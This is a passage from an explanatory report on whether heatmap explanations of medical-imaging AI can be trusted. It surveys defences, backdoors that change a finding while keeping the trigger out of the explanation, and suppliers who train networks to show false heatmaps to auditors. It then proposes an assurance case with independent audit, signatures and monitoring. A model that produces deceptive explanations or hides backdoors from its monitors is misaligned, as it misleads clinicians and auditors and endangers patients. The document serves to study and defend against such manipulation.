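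The AI Act also provides for fines if a company responds to a request from a notified body or national authority with misleading information. This provision fits fairwashing better than Article 15 does, because in fairwashing the supplier deceives an auditor. General laws and these fines already have legal force, but the high-risk duties that would prompt many such requests do not yet apply.

These laws punish deception but do not require evidence of faithfulness before a sale. An authority would first have to discover that an explanation was misleading, which can be difficult even with access to the network. The supplier might also avoid making a false statement by choosing the most flattering of several defensible explanations, or by wording the label cautiously. If the label said that a heatmap showed "areas of interest", the supplier would be claiming much less than if it said that the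 heatmap showed the reason for the diagnosis.

### Why a duty to explain can encourage deception

Credit law expressly requires that reasons match the actual decision, while medical device law does not. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The statute and regulation are binding, while the commentary is the government's official interpretation.

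The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. That right concerns automated decisions with significant effects, so it would not normally cover a scan that a doctor reviews before making a diagnosis.

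The AI Act will add to these duties. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, so Article 86 can apply to a refused loan, but it does not ordinarily apply to an AI reading of a radiograph. The law firm Paul Weiss gives the same December 2027 date for the high-risk duties on credit scoring.

The duty to give reasons helps applicants correct errors and challenge discrimination, but it also creates a motive to mislead. A lender whose model illegally penalises women would incriminate itself by giving the true reason, so it has a strong incentive to cite low income instead. The applicant usually sees only one decision and cannot easily tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

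In the earlier lending example, a bank hid a model's reliance on gender behind large weights for income and tax. A program that chose reasons by weight size would report tax or income as the principal reason for a refusal, giving the lender numbers to support a false statement.

This would violate the purpose of the credit rules, but an investigator might not notice. Requiring faithful reasons therefore gives regulators a standard to enforce, but not a way to detect every violation.

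Hospital suppliers have a weaker motive to manipulate a model's explanations today because medical device law rarely makes approval depend on them. If regulators began to reject products whose heatmaps highlighted scanner markers, a supplier could stop the model from relying on the markers or train it to produce heatmaps that don't show them. Changing the heatmaps might be cheaper, and either approach could satisfy an assessor who looked only at the heatmaps. A new duty to explain would need to come with independent tests of the model's behaviour, which current device law does not specify.

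## Defences and how well they hold

Most technical defences are designed to keep explanations stable, so that a slight change to a scan cannot move the heatmap far. Stability alone is not enough, because a heatmap that always marked the middle of the chest would be stable but useless. Nearly all of these defences also assume that the attacker alters the scan and that the supplier is honest.

### Smoothing the explanation

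Attacks on images exploit slopes that change over very short distances. Averaging the slope over many noisy copies of the image removes much of that variation. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_2)$, the gradient for the second feature swings between 1 and −1. If the software adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $s$ to $x_2$ and averages the results, the gradient becomes

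$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(100(x_2+\eta))\big] = e^{-(100s)^2/2}\cos(100x_2).$$

With $s=0.03$ the first factor is about 0.01, so the second feature almost vanishes from the map wherever the attacker moves the image. This is correct here because the ripple never contributes more than 0.01 to the score. But the factor depends on how fine the ripple is, not on its height, so smoothing would suppress an equally fine pattern just as strongly even if that pattern decided the finding.

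SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The softplus copy of the network that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed needs less computation, because it processes each image once instead of 10 to 50 times. The original network still makes the predictions, so accuracy does not change. The curvature of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so lowering $\beta$ from 100 to 1 reduces the maximum from 25 to 0.25. The researchers found that values of $\beta$ around 1 worked well. They proved that for a network with one layer, the softplus copy gives the same gradient as averaging over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. For deeper networks, they found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

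Both methods recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated photographs. They were also much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed explanations when the attacker targeted the smoothed version directly. SmoothGrad did less well in Zhang and colleagues' corner test on chest radiographs, where direct attacks brought its maps close to the target. Smoothing can make an attack harder, but hospitals can't rely on it to prevent one.

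Adding too much noise can make an explanation less faithful to the network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on handwritten digits. As smoothing increased, the maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the image. Their infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the network's response to such changes, fell at first and then rose.

### Certified robustness

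An experiment can show only that particular attacks failed. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses smoothing to obtain a guarantee against every change below a stated size. The method makes many noisy copies of an image. In each copy, it gives a 1 to the pixels with the largest gradients, for example the top 10%, and a 0 to the rest. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it received a 1.

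Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\rho$ the largest change allowed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. At least $i$ of the $K$ most important pixels stay in the top $K$ if

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(h_{[i]}\big)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge h_{[2K-i]},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the image by $\rho$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\rho/\sigma$ standard deviations, which limits how far any score can move. The factor of 2 allows for one pixel's score falling while a rival's rises. With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.2$, a pixel that scores 0.90 is certain to stay ahead of any pixel that now scores 0.83 or less. Knowing about the defence does not help an attacker get around this.

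The scores are estimates, so in practice the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. It also takes a lot of computing. With the usual 50 noisy copies, sampling error alone would require a gap of 0.79 between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad still gave no useful guarantee, so they converted the gradients to ones and zeros.

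The guarantee also covers only very small changes. Levine and colleagues calculated it for a total change of $\rho=0.03$ on colour images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each value by about 0.02 of one brightness step on an 8-bit display. In the medical experiments by Repetto and colleagues, the attack could change each pixel by up to two steps. Changing every value in an image this size by two steps would give a total change of about 3.0, or 100 times the certified limit. Real attacks may make smaller changes, and a map may stay stable beyond the limit, but the guarantee does not cover a total change of 3.0.

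*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to individual pixels. The method certifies that a pixel stays among the most important, that it stays outside that group, or neither. The researchers tested 12 explanation methods on five networks that classify everyday photographs, with a limit of 0.10. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the prediction, performed best overall. For most other gradient-based methods, the researchers could certify almost no pixels when they calculated the map at the input.

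Their results also show why a certificate does not establish faithfulness. A certificate shows that the pixels a map ranks as most important will stay largely the same under attack, even if the map was wrong to begin with. When they calculated gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer of one network, both methods produced almost the same grid pattern for every picture. These maps were among the easiest to certify, but they located the right object no better than chance. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the network's confidence fall steeply, which evaluators normally take as a sign of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues think the grid-shaped deletions damaged the picture without identifying what the network had used.

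Sarpong and Commey overlooked these results when they still listed certifiable explanations as an open question in July 2026. However, nobody appears to have produced a certificate that takes little enough computation for routine use and is also large enough to cover the attacks on medical scans.

### Training a more stable network

A developer can also reduce the network's curvature during training. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) added a penalty for sharp curvature and found that it consistently made explanations more robust on a range of image networks. The penalty slows training because it involves second derivatives.

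Low curvature does not always keep the same pixels at the top of the ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, considered the gap $g_{ij}$ between the importance scores of two pixels. If an attacker can move the image by at most $\epsilon$, the average gap along the way is at least

$$g_{ij}-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i-H_j\|,$$

where $H_i$ describes how quickly pixel $i$'s score changes as the image changes. A curvature penalty shrinks the second term. If the gap is close to zero, however, a slight alteration can still swap the two pixels. In one of the paper's examples, the altered map that was numerically closer to the original shared only 36% of its 50 most important pixels, while a more distant one shared 92%.

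Chen and colleagues therefore also reward the network for a wide gap between the most important pixels and the rest. They report more stable explanations with no loss of accuracy. But this reward favours heatmaps in which some pixels clearly stand out, even if the network relies on many pixels about equally, so a developer would have to check faithfulness separately.

Adversarial training includes deliberately altered images in the training data. How well it protects explanations depends on whether the images are altered to change the network's predictions or its explanations. Levine and colleagues trained one network on digits altered to change its predictions. When they attacked its explanations, 58.5% of the most important pixels remained among the most important, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. Training on images altered to change the explanations raised this to more than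 80%, with a slight loss of accuracy.

That result contradicts the review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which concludes that all findings in the literature directly tie the robustness of explanations to the robustness of the model. Some evidence does support the review. In the infidelity study, a digit network trained to resist attacks on its predictions had less sensitive and more faithful explanations by the study's own measures. But a developer cannot count on this benefit and would have to attack the explanations to check for it.

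Adversarial training is slow because the developer has to run a new attack at every step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this calculation in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* by moving each training image at right angles to its gradient and training the network to keep the same output. On small pictures of clothing, 70% of the most important pixels remained so after the strongest attack designed to suppress them, compared with 48% for a softplus network without this training. Accuracy was 87.0%, slightly below the 88.4% of a network trained for the weakest attack. On handwritten digits, however, one weak attack did slightly more damage with the defence than without it.

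### What the radiologists' ratings measure

Han, Nebelung and colleagues applied adversarial training to medical scans in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021). Ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy on their two smaller datasets. They suspected the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, so they gave ordinary and altered images separate sets of these layers. With this change, called dual batch normalisation, the network's AUC did not differ significantly from a standard network's. On 22,433 chest X-rays from another institution, the network was slightly worse at detecting enlarged hearts, oedema and atelectasis.

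Six radiologists then rated gradient maps for 100 images from each dataset. A score of 0 meant the highlighted areas had no relation to the disease, and 5 meant they pointed to it clearly.

| Scans | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

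The improvement is large, but the best average score is only 2.69. On the researchers' scale, 2 means a "doubtful" link between the map and the disease, and 3 means a definite but partial one. The standard gradient maps were also a weak comparison, because the radiologists found them almost useless.

These ratings measure plausibility, because the radiologists judged whether each map pointed to the disease, not whether the network had used the highlighted area. They would probably give a low score to a map that correctly showed the network relying on a shortcut such as a chest drain. Han and colleagues believe that adversarial training brings the network's reasoning closer to clinical expectations. They could be right, since the training could discourage a network from relying on faint patterns that people cannot see. To test this, they would need to alter the highlighted areas and compare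 the effect on the two networks' predictions.

The researchers attacked only the predictions, so the study does not show that the maps resist manipulation either. They attribute the network's accuracy to the layers for ordinary images and its robustness to the layers for altered ones. A hospital would not know whether a scan had been altered, so it is unclear whether a single setting would provide both accuracy and robustness.

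### Combining explanation methods

An attack designed for one explanation method often works poorly on another. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) found this by attacking guided backpropagation and then examining the same images with layer-wise relevance propagation. A natural defence is to average the maps from several methods. If an attacker completely falsifies one of three equally weighted maps, the other two still make up two-thirds of the average.

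Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, report that an average of heatmaps from several methods resisted attacks on everyday photographs better than any single method, even when the attacker knew the network's weights and which methods the defence combined. The defence needs only modest extra computation, since the software calculates a few maps instead of one.

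However, an averaged map is harder to interpret, because gradients and integrated gradients measure different things and their average measures neither. The 2019 experiments also included guided backpropagation in the average. That method failed Adebayo and colleagues' random-weight test on photographs, so some of the average's stability may come from tracing edges in the picture.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right. If three methods each misled the reader on 20% of scans and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only 0.8%. If the errors had a common cause, the figure could be as high as 20%. Many methods do have a common cause of error, because they use gradients from the same network. The network that Anders and colleagues altered would have passed a comparison of three methods, because all three gave the same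 false map.

### Screening the scans

Another defence looks for signs of tampering before the network reads a scan. Detectors may search for the marks of known attacks or for unusual activity inside the network. Other tools try to remove the alteration by reconstructing a clean version of the image.

Noppel and Wressnegger expect many of these tools to work against attacks on explanations, because such attacks need at least as much alteration as attacks on predictions. But they knew of no study that had tested image-cleaning tools against these attacks. They make an exception for detectors that themselves rely on explanations. Attackers can evade these detectors, as the disguised backdoors described earlier did.

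False alarms would be a problem in a hospital. Suppose one scan in 10,000 is altered, and a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Of every 10,000 scans, it would flag about 101, and only about one of those would be altered. Reconstructing every scan would avoid the alarms, but it could also remove a small lesion or add a feature the patient does not have. Developers would have to test for such errors before using reconstruction in diagnosis.

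### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence may appear to work only because the test attack was designed for the undefended system. In a proper test, the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to change the defended explanation that the hospital displays, under the same limits on the image and the prediction as in the original attack. Hospitals cannot rely on secrecy, since the supplier's staff know the method and outsiders may work it out from the product.

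Some defences make the attacker's calculation fail without removing the weakness. Most attacks follow a gradient, and the certified method's ones and zeros do not provide a gradient to follow. Levine and colleagues therefore attacked a relaxed version of their method, using a substitute network to calculate the alterations. It was much more robust than SmoothGrad, but only about as robust as a variant that averages squared gradients, for which they had found no useful guarantee. Chen and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the ranking of pixels manipulated explanations more effectively than earlier attacks, so testing a defence only against the earlier attacks would overstate its strength.

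By 2023, few researchers had tested whether attackers could circumvent defences of explanations. Baniecki and Biecek's survey that year called such attempts "currently unexplored", which is a little too strong, because Dombrowski and colleagues and Rieger and Hansen had already tested their defences against attackers who knew about them. But both teams designed the attacks themselves, and independent researchers would have more reason to keep looking for a failure.

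A defence against one kind of attack can make another easier. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that stable explanations help an attacker who wants to change the finding while keeping the heatmap the same. Requiring the heatmap to change whenever the finding does would expose that attacker, but it would help one who wants to change both. A hospital that stabilises its heatmaps therefore has to protect its predictions as well.

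### Protection against a dishonest supplier

These defences offer little protection when the supplier is the attacker, because the supplier chooses the network, the explanation method and any defence. It can train the network to give maps that are still false after smoothing or averaging. It might even easily obtain an excellent certificate for a network like the one Heo and colleagues trained to highlight the edge of every picture, because the maps would hardly change.

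A few defences address altered models. Anders and colleagues proposed the projection onto the data surface, which is difficult to calculate for large images. Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor by alternately removing parts of the network and retraining it on clean data. Noppel and Wressnegger expect it to work against some backdoors that falsify explanations, but they are unsure whether it works against those that leave the prediction unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek found that no existing defence of explanations clearly addressed backdoors or poisoned training data.

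Defences have made more progress against models that deceive LIME and SHAP by behaving well on unrealistic inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe methods that generate more realistic inputs or discard abnormal ones before calculating the explanation. In one experiment on crime data, this partly uncovered a model's hidden reliance on race. Most tests of these methods used tabular data, and an unrealistic record in a table is easier to recognise than an unrealistic patch of lung in a scan.

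The same survey describes work by Wicker and colleagues that certifies explanations against changes to the network's weights as well as to the image. Such a certificate could protect an approved network against slight tampering, but it would not help a hospital buying a new product, because the original network must already be trustworthy.

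## Checks to complete before an explanation is relied on

None of these defences guarantees that an explanation is true, so a hospital has to decide how far to rely on explanations to protect patients. It could rely on the system's tested performance and stop treating explanations of individual cases as a safeguard. It could require models that people can follow without a separate explanation. Or it could keep post-hoc explanations and test them like any other component that could harm a patient.

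### Relying on validated performance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rely on tested performance, for reasons that Holm (2023) describes in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. A heatmap shows which area mattered to the network but not what about that area mattered, and clinicians tend to assume that the network used the same features they see. Developers should therefore test the system on many different populations and show that patients do better. Medicine already accepts some drugs whose workings nobody can fully explain, because trials show that they work.

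*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues that a clinician may wrongly reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. Security is another reason to omit heatmaps from a product, since an attacker then has none to forge.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanation. They accept that explanations cannot replace clinical trials, but think developers can use them to discard implausible models before a trial starts. They also question the comparison with drugs, noting that only specialists may operate radiography machines because using them safely requires some knowledge of how they work and fail.

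Validation is also less common than it would need to be for the argument to hold. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals tested their models on outside data. But that figure covers research papers rather than products, and it is mainly a reason to validate more.

Holm's objection concerns decisions that doctors share with patients. If a system recommends removing both breasts, a patient needs to know why it recommended this over other treatments, and can't learn that from its accuracy record. The objection is weaker for a tool that detects pneumonia, because the radiologist can examine the scan and give the patient a medical reason.

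Validation on ordinary scans cannot rule out a backdoor or an attack that changes the model's finding. Removing the heatmap prevents attacks on the explanation, but the finding still needs its own security tests.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" to some extent, because an explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases and nobody knows which ones, users can't trust it in any particular case.

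An explanation can also predict a model's answers well while using different features from the model. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may instead use criminal history and age, which are correlated with race.

Rudin therefore recommends models whose structure people can follow, and disputes that such models are necessarily less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and number of past crimes. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.

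Holm replies that a simplified explanation can still be useful. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any gas, but it helps people understand how gases behave. This is a fair answer to the claim that an inexact explanation is worthless, but scientists know when the gas law fails, and users of a heatmap usually don't know when the heatmap does.

A chest radiograph model by Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, supports Rudin on accuracy. The model divides the image into 64 squares and uses the same network to score each one separately. If $z_i$ is the score for square $i$, the probability of a disease is

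$$\hat y=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the average score into a number between 0 and 1. The basic heatmap shows the values of $z_i$, so it correctly shows how much each square contributed. The model's AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network of the same type.

The brightest point of the model's heatmaps fell inside the radiologists' outline of the abnormality in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM. So a heatmap can match the model's calculation exactly and still have its brightest point outside the outline more than half the time. The heatmap also does not show why a square received its score, because an ordinary deep network produced that score.

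An attacker could in principle alter a scan so that one square's score rises and another's falls by the same amount. The heatmap would change while the probability stayed the same, and the heatmap would still be faithful to what the network computed from the altered scan. Wienholt and colleagues also offer smoother maps, made by shifting the image many times and averaging the results, but a smoothed map is no longer an exact breakdown of the single prediction the clinician sees.

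### Weaknesses of prototype models

Prototype models, a popular kind of interpretable model, compare parts of a scan with stored examples. They compare the network's internal numbers, not the pictures a person sees. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that parts the network treats as similar can look different to a person. After a change to the image too small for people to notice, a bird classifier matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach but still identified the species correctly.

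Their other experiment needed no attacker. They trained the classifier on pictures that were compressed for half the species. When they tested it on uncompressed versions, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same. The network had learned to use traces of compression, and the prototypes did not clearly show this. The same could happen if two hospitals stored their scans differently.

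In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with parts of car photographs. The best network still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for one with bird prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in prototype models for skin lesions and bone X-rays. The backdoors changed the finding in about 85% of images with the trigger and kept the trigger out of the explanation.

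Concept bottleneck models are expected to be harder to manipulate in these ways. These models first predict named features, such as an opacity in the lower lung, and then calculate the finding from those features alone. A radiologist can check a feature against the scan, but the model could still have predicted the feature from something irrelevant.

Few researchers test whether prototype explanations are faithful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 medical imaging papers in detail. Of these, 26 offered explicit explanations based on image parts or cases, and only four of the 26 tested faithfulness.

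Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, describe their study as the first to use data from outside institutions to test an interpretable deep learning model that classifies lesions. On this data, the model was worse at classifying the edges of masses but still focused on the relevant parts of the lesion. That focus is encouraging, but it is closer to evidence that the model's explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

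Prototypes can also create a privacy problem. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as prototypes so that clinicians can see an actual medical record. Showing these records, like showing similar past cases, discloses training data to anyone who uses the model.

### Testing explanations as safety components

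Post-hoc explanations can be useful when they are right, which is the best argument for keeping them. Marking the relevant area on an X-ray has improved physicians' diagnoses, and heatmaps have helped researchers find shortcuts. A hospital could use an explanation for a limited purpose, test whether it serves that purpose, and remove it if it doesn't. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly says that explanations can contribute to a safety argument but are not enough on their own.

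Clinicians may trust an approved heatmap for purposes that nobody tested. The tests are expensive, and many current heatmaps might fail them. If one fails, the hospital should stop showing it and rely on the system's validated performance, which every system needs anyway. Models that are interpretable by design need the same tests, since their explanations can also mislead.

### An assurance case for a chest radiograph tool

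An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) notes that the FDA strongly recommends one for new infusion pumps. *State of the Practice for Medical Imaging Software* (2024) describes one for an existing imaging program, in which four smaller claims support the main claim that the program is correct.

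Developers often draw these arguments as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation. According to *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024), the notation's six main elements are goals, strategies, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to find but does not prove the conclusion. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the meaning of such notations is still largely informal.

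Suppose a hospital wants to use a tool that detects pneumonia on frontal chest radiographs of adults and marks one region in red. The claim might be:

> When the tool reports pneumonia, the marked region affected its score more than other regions of the same size.

The intended user is a radiologist who already has the scan open and uses the mark to decide where to look again. The claim does not mean that the finding is correct, that the marked region contains pneumonia, or that the rest of the lung is healthy. A doctor should not use the mark to choose a biopsy site, and an auditor should not treat it as proof that the network avoids shortcuts.

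The threat model has to include people with different kinds of access:

| Possible attacker | What the attacker can do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the hospital network | Change scans or heatmaps in transit | Digital signatures |
| Person who submits a scan from elsewhere | Change the scan before the hospital receives it | Attack tests, and a label showing that the scan's origin is unverified |
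| Supplier or member of its staff | Change the network, the software or the test results | Independent audit |
| Person who can read many explanations | Extract private data or copy the model | Privacy tests and access limits |

The supplier should not assume that an explanation method is safe just because nobody has published an attack on it. Pachl and colleagues found only a few studies of attacks on counterfactuals, concept-based explanations and interpretable models such as decision trees, so these methods may have few known attacks only because few researchers have looked for them.

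### Evidence for the claim

To test faithfulness, an evaluator could replace the marked region with realistic healthy lung and record how far the pneumonia score falls. The evaluator would repeat this for 20 other randomly chosen regions of the same size, and count the scan as a failure if replacing any of them lowered the score at least as much. A heatmap that marked regions at random would pass on only about one scan in 21. Random regions could miss a small scanner marker, so the evaluator should also test markers, tubes and the edges of the image.

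The result may depend on how the evaluator fills the gap, so the heatmap should pass with at least two filling methods. The heatmap should also change when the evaluator randomises the network's weights. The evaluator should then try the explanation method on images where the right answer is known. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides a customisable dataset for this, with known attributes to compare with the model's explanations. Success on such images would support the method but would not prove that it works on real radiographs.

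The evaluator could test an explanation's stability by compressing, resizing and slightly brightening each scan, as hospital software might. Counting how often the area the explanation marks moves to a different part of the lung is more useful here than a similarity score such as SSIM.

An independent team that knows the network, the explanation method and any defence should test resistance to attack. It should try to move the explanation's mark on the image without changing the network's finding, and then try the reverse. The tests should use the whole path from the scanner to the screen, because compression along the way might weaken an attack. A robustness certificate would be useful evidence for image changes smaller than its limit.

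A privacy test should measure how many training patients an attacker can identify with the heatmap and without it. The evaluator needs many scans from people who were not in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 such scans would produce only one false alarm on average, too few for a reliable estimate, while 10,000 would produce about ten.

To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to see the AI's finding alone, with the original heatmap, or with an attacked one. Many of the findings should be wrong, and the main outcome should be how often radiologists accept the wrong ones. Some correct findings should have a false heatmap, to test whether it leads radiologists to the wrong part of the image.

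Such a study has to be large. In the University of Michigan experiment, 457 clinicians were too few to establish whether heatmaps reduced the harm from a biased model. With four times as many clinicians and the same estimated benefit of 2.3 percentage points, the confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 4.8 points. That still would not prove a benefit, but it would rule out additional harm of more than about 0.2 points. If the heatmap has other uses, a hospital could reasonably require only evidence that any additional harm is very small.

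### What 299 successful cases can show

Suppose the evaluator runs the faithfulness test on $n$ randomly chosen scans and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the true failure rate is 1% ($p=0.01$), the probability of finding no failures in 299 scans ($n=299$) is just under 5%. An evaluator who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one scan fails, the evaluator needs 473 scans in total to support the same conclusion. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take 2,995 scans without a failure.

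The calculation is valid only if the scans are an independent random sample of those the tool will read and the evaluator defined a failure in advance. A sample from one hospital does not establish the failure rate at another. If only 30 of the 299 scans came from portable scanners, the results would support a failure rate below about 9.5% for portable scans, not below 1%.

The evaluator also needs a separate sample of wrong findings, because a misleading explanation is especially dangerous when the finding is wrong. If 10% of the tool's pneumonia reports are wrong, finding 299 wrong ones would require about 2,990 reports.

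The supplier must also report every attempt. A heatmap with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-scan test. If the supplier repeated the test on 14 new sets of 299 scans, the chance of at least one pass would be about 50%.

The 1% limit does not apply to scans that an attacker selects. If a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally in one scan in a million, a random sample of 299 would include it only about 0.03% of the time, but an attacker could add it to any scan and make the explanation fail every time. An attacker could also exploit ordinary failures without a backdoor. If explanations fail on 0.5% of scans, an archive of 10,000 suitable scans would contain about 50 that the attacker could use.

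Attack tests have a similar limit. If an attack fails on all 299 randomly chosen scans, that suggests the attack rarely works, but someone could still invent a better one.

### Signing scans and software

A digital signature lets a hospital detect changes to a file. The scanner calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The AI software checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel since the scanner signed the file, the check fails. The DICOM standard already supports digital signatures.

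For the pneumonia tool, the AI software should also sign its result, with one signature covering the scan, the finding, the heatmap and the software version. An intruder could then not attach a genuine heatmap from another patient without invalidating the signature. The viewing software must check the signature and warn the radiologist if it is missing or invalid.

A valid signature does not prove that a heatmap is correct, because a supplier can sign a false one and a thief with the secret key can sign anything. Legitimate compression also changes a file, which invalidates its signature, so the software that compresses a scan would have to check the original signature and then add its own.

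Signing the software helps a hospital confirm that the supplier delivered the version an auditor approved. It does not protect against a fault or backdoor already in that version.

### Giving an independent auditor access

An auditor who receives only heatmaps has to trust the supplier. To test the explanations properly, the auditor needs the network's weights, the explanation code and permission to run the network on scans that the supplier has not seen. Access to the training data would help the auditor test privacy and search for shortcuts.

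The auditor should first calculate the heatmaps independently and compare them with those the product displays. This would expose software that takes its heatmaps from a different model, but not a network trained to produce false ones. To detect such a network, the auditor could try explanation methods the supplier did not expect, then alter parts of real scans and check how the product's findings change. The tests with altered scans matter more, because one altered network can fool several explanation methods.

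The auditor should not depend on the supplier to choose the test cases or decide which results to publish. Even with full access, the auditor may miss a well-hidden backdoor, so the assurance case should list this as a remaining risk.

The supplier should also report exactly how it calculates the heatmap. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for explanations that assign scores to features. Their survey identifies five choices that can affect the result, though not all apply to every method: how the method treats absent features, which baseline it uses, which path it takes from the baseline to the image, how it alters the image, and how it passes credit through the network. A completed checklist would help the auditor reproduce the heatmap, but even an honestly completed one would not show that the heatmap is faithful to the model.

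### Monitoring after release

The hospital should log the software version, the finding, the heatmap and the radiologist's decision for each scan. Investigators could then recalculate a suspicious heatmap and compare it with the one the radiologist saw. If the explanation method uses random noise, the log must also include the seed used to generate it. These logs need the same protection as other patient data.

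Recalculating a random sample of heatmaps could reveal widespread tampering. If an intruder replaced 60 heatmaps and the hospital checked 5% of all its heatmaps, it would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one false one. If the intruder replaced only one, the chance would be 5%. Grad-CAM needs little computation, so a hospital that uses it could check every heatmap overnight.

The hospital could also run the same reference scans every day. If the software has not changed, their heatmaps should stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences. For patients' scans, the hospital could track how often the mark falls outside the lungs on each scanner. An increase might have an innocent cause, such as a new scanner, but it would give staff a reason to investigate.

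After updating the network, the supplier should repeat the tests of faithfulness, stability, resistance to attacks and privacy, even if accuracy has not changed. It should also repeat the study with radiologists if the heatmap looks different, covers different kinds of error or has a new purpose. Changing the explanation software or the image compression could also affect the results, even if the network stays the same.

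### Which checks already exist

The tests draw on published work, but the exact combination and pass marks would be new. The table separates the two.

| Area | Published method or standard | Proposed for the pneumonia tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Randomising weights, altering image regions, using data with known attributes | Comparison with 20 other regions and a limit on failures |
| Stability | Comparing heatmaps after small image changes or retraining | Counting moves between parts of the lung |
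| Attacks | Tests by attackers who know the defence, certificates for small changes | Independent attacks on the whole path from scanner to screen |
| Privacy | Membership attacks with and without explanations | A limit on the leakage that the heatmap may add |
| Decisions | Randomised studies with wrong findings | A group that sees attacked heatmaps |
| Signing | Digital signatures in DICOM | One signature for the scan, finding, heatmap and software version |
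| Monitoring | Monitoring of diagnostic accuracy | Daily reference heatmaps and recalculation of stored ones |

A published method is not necessarily a good one. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023) recommends using PSC to validate heatmaps before anyone relies on them. However, PSC is insensitive to scale, so it can't replace the other tests. The proposed pass marks also need to be tested. It is not known whether any current heatmap could pass the 20-region test on 299 scans.

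### Evidence for clinicians, buyers and regulators

A clinician needs much less detail than an auditor, but the information has to be available at the moment of the decision:

| Reader | Decision | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to look again at the marked region | What the mark means, when it often fails, and how it affects colleagues when the finding is wrong |
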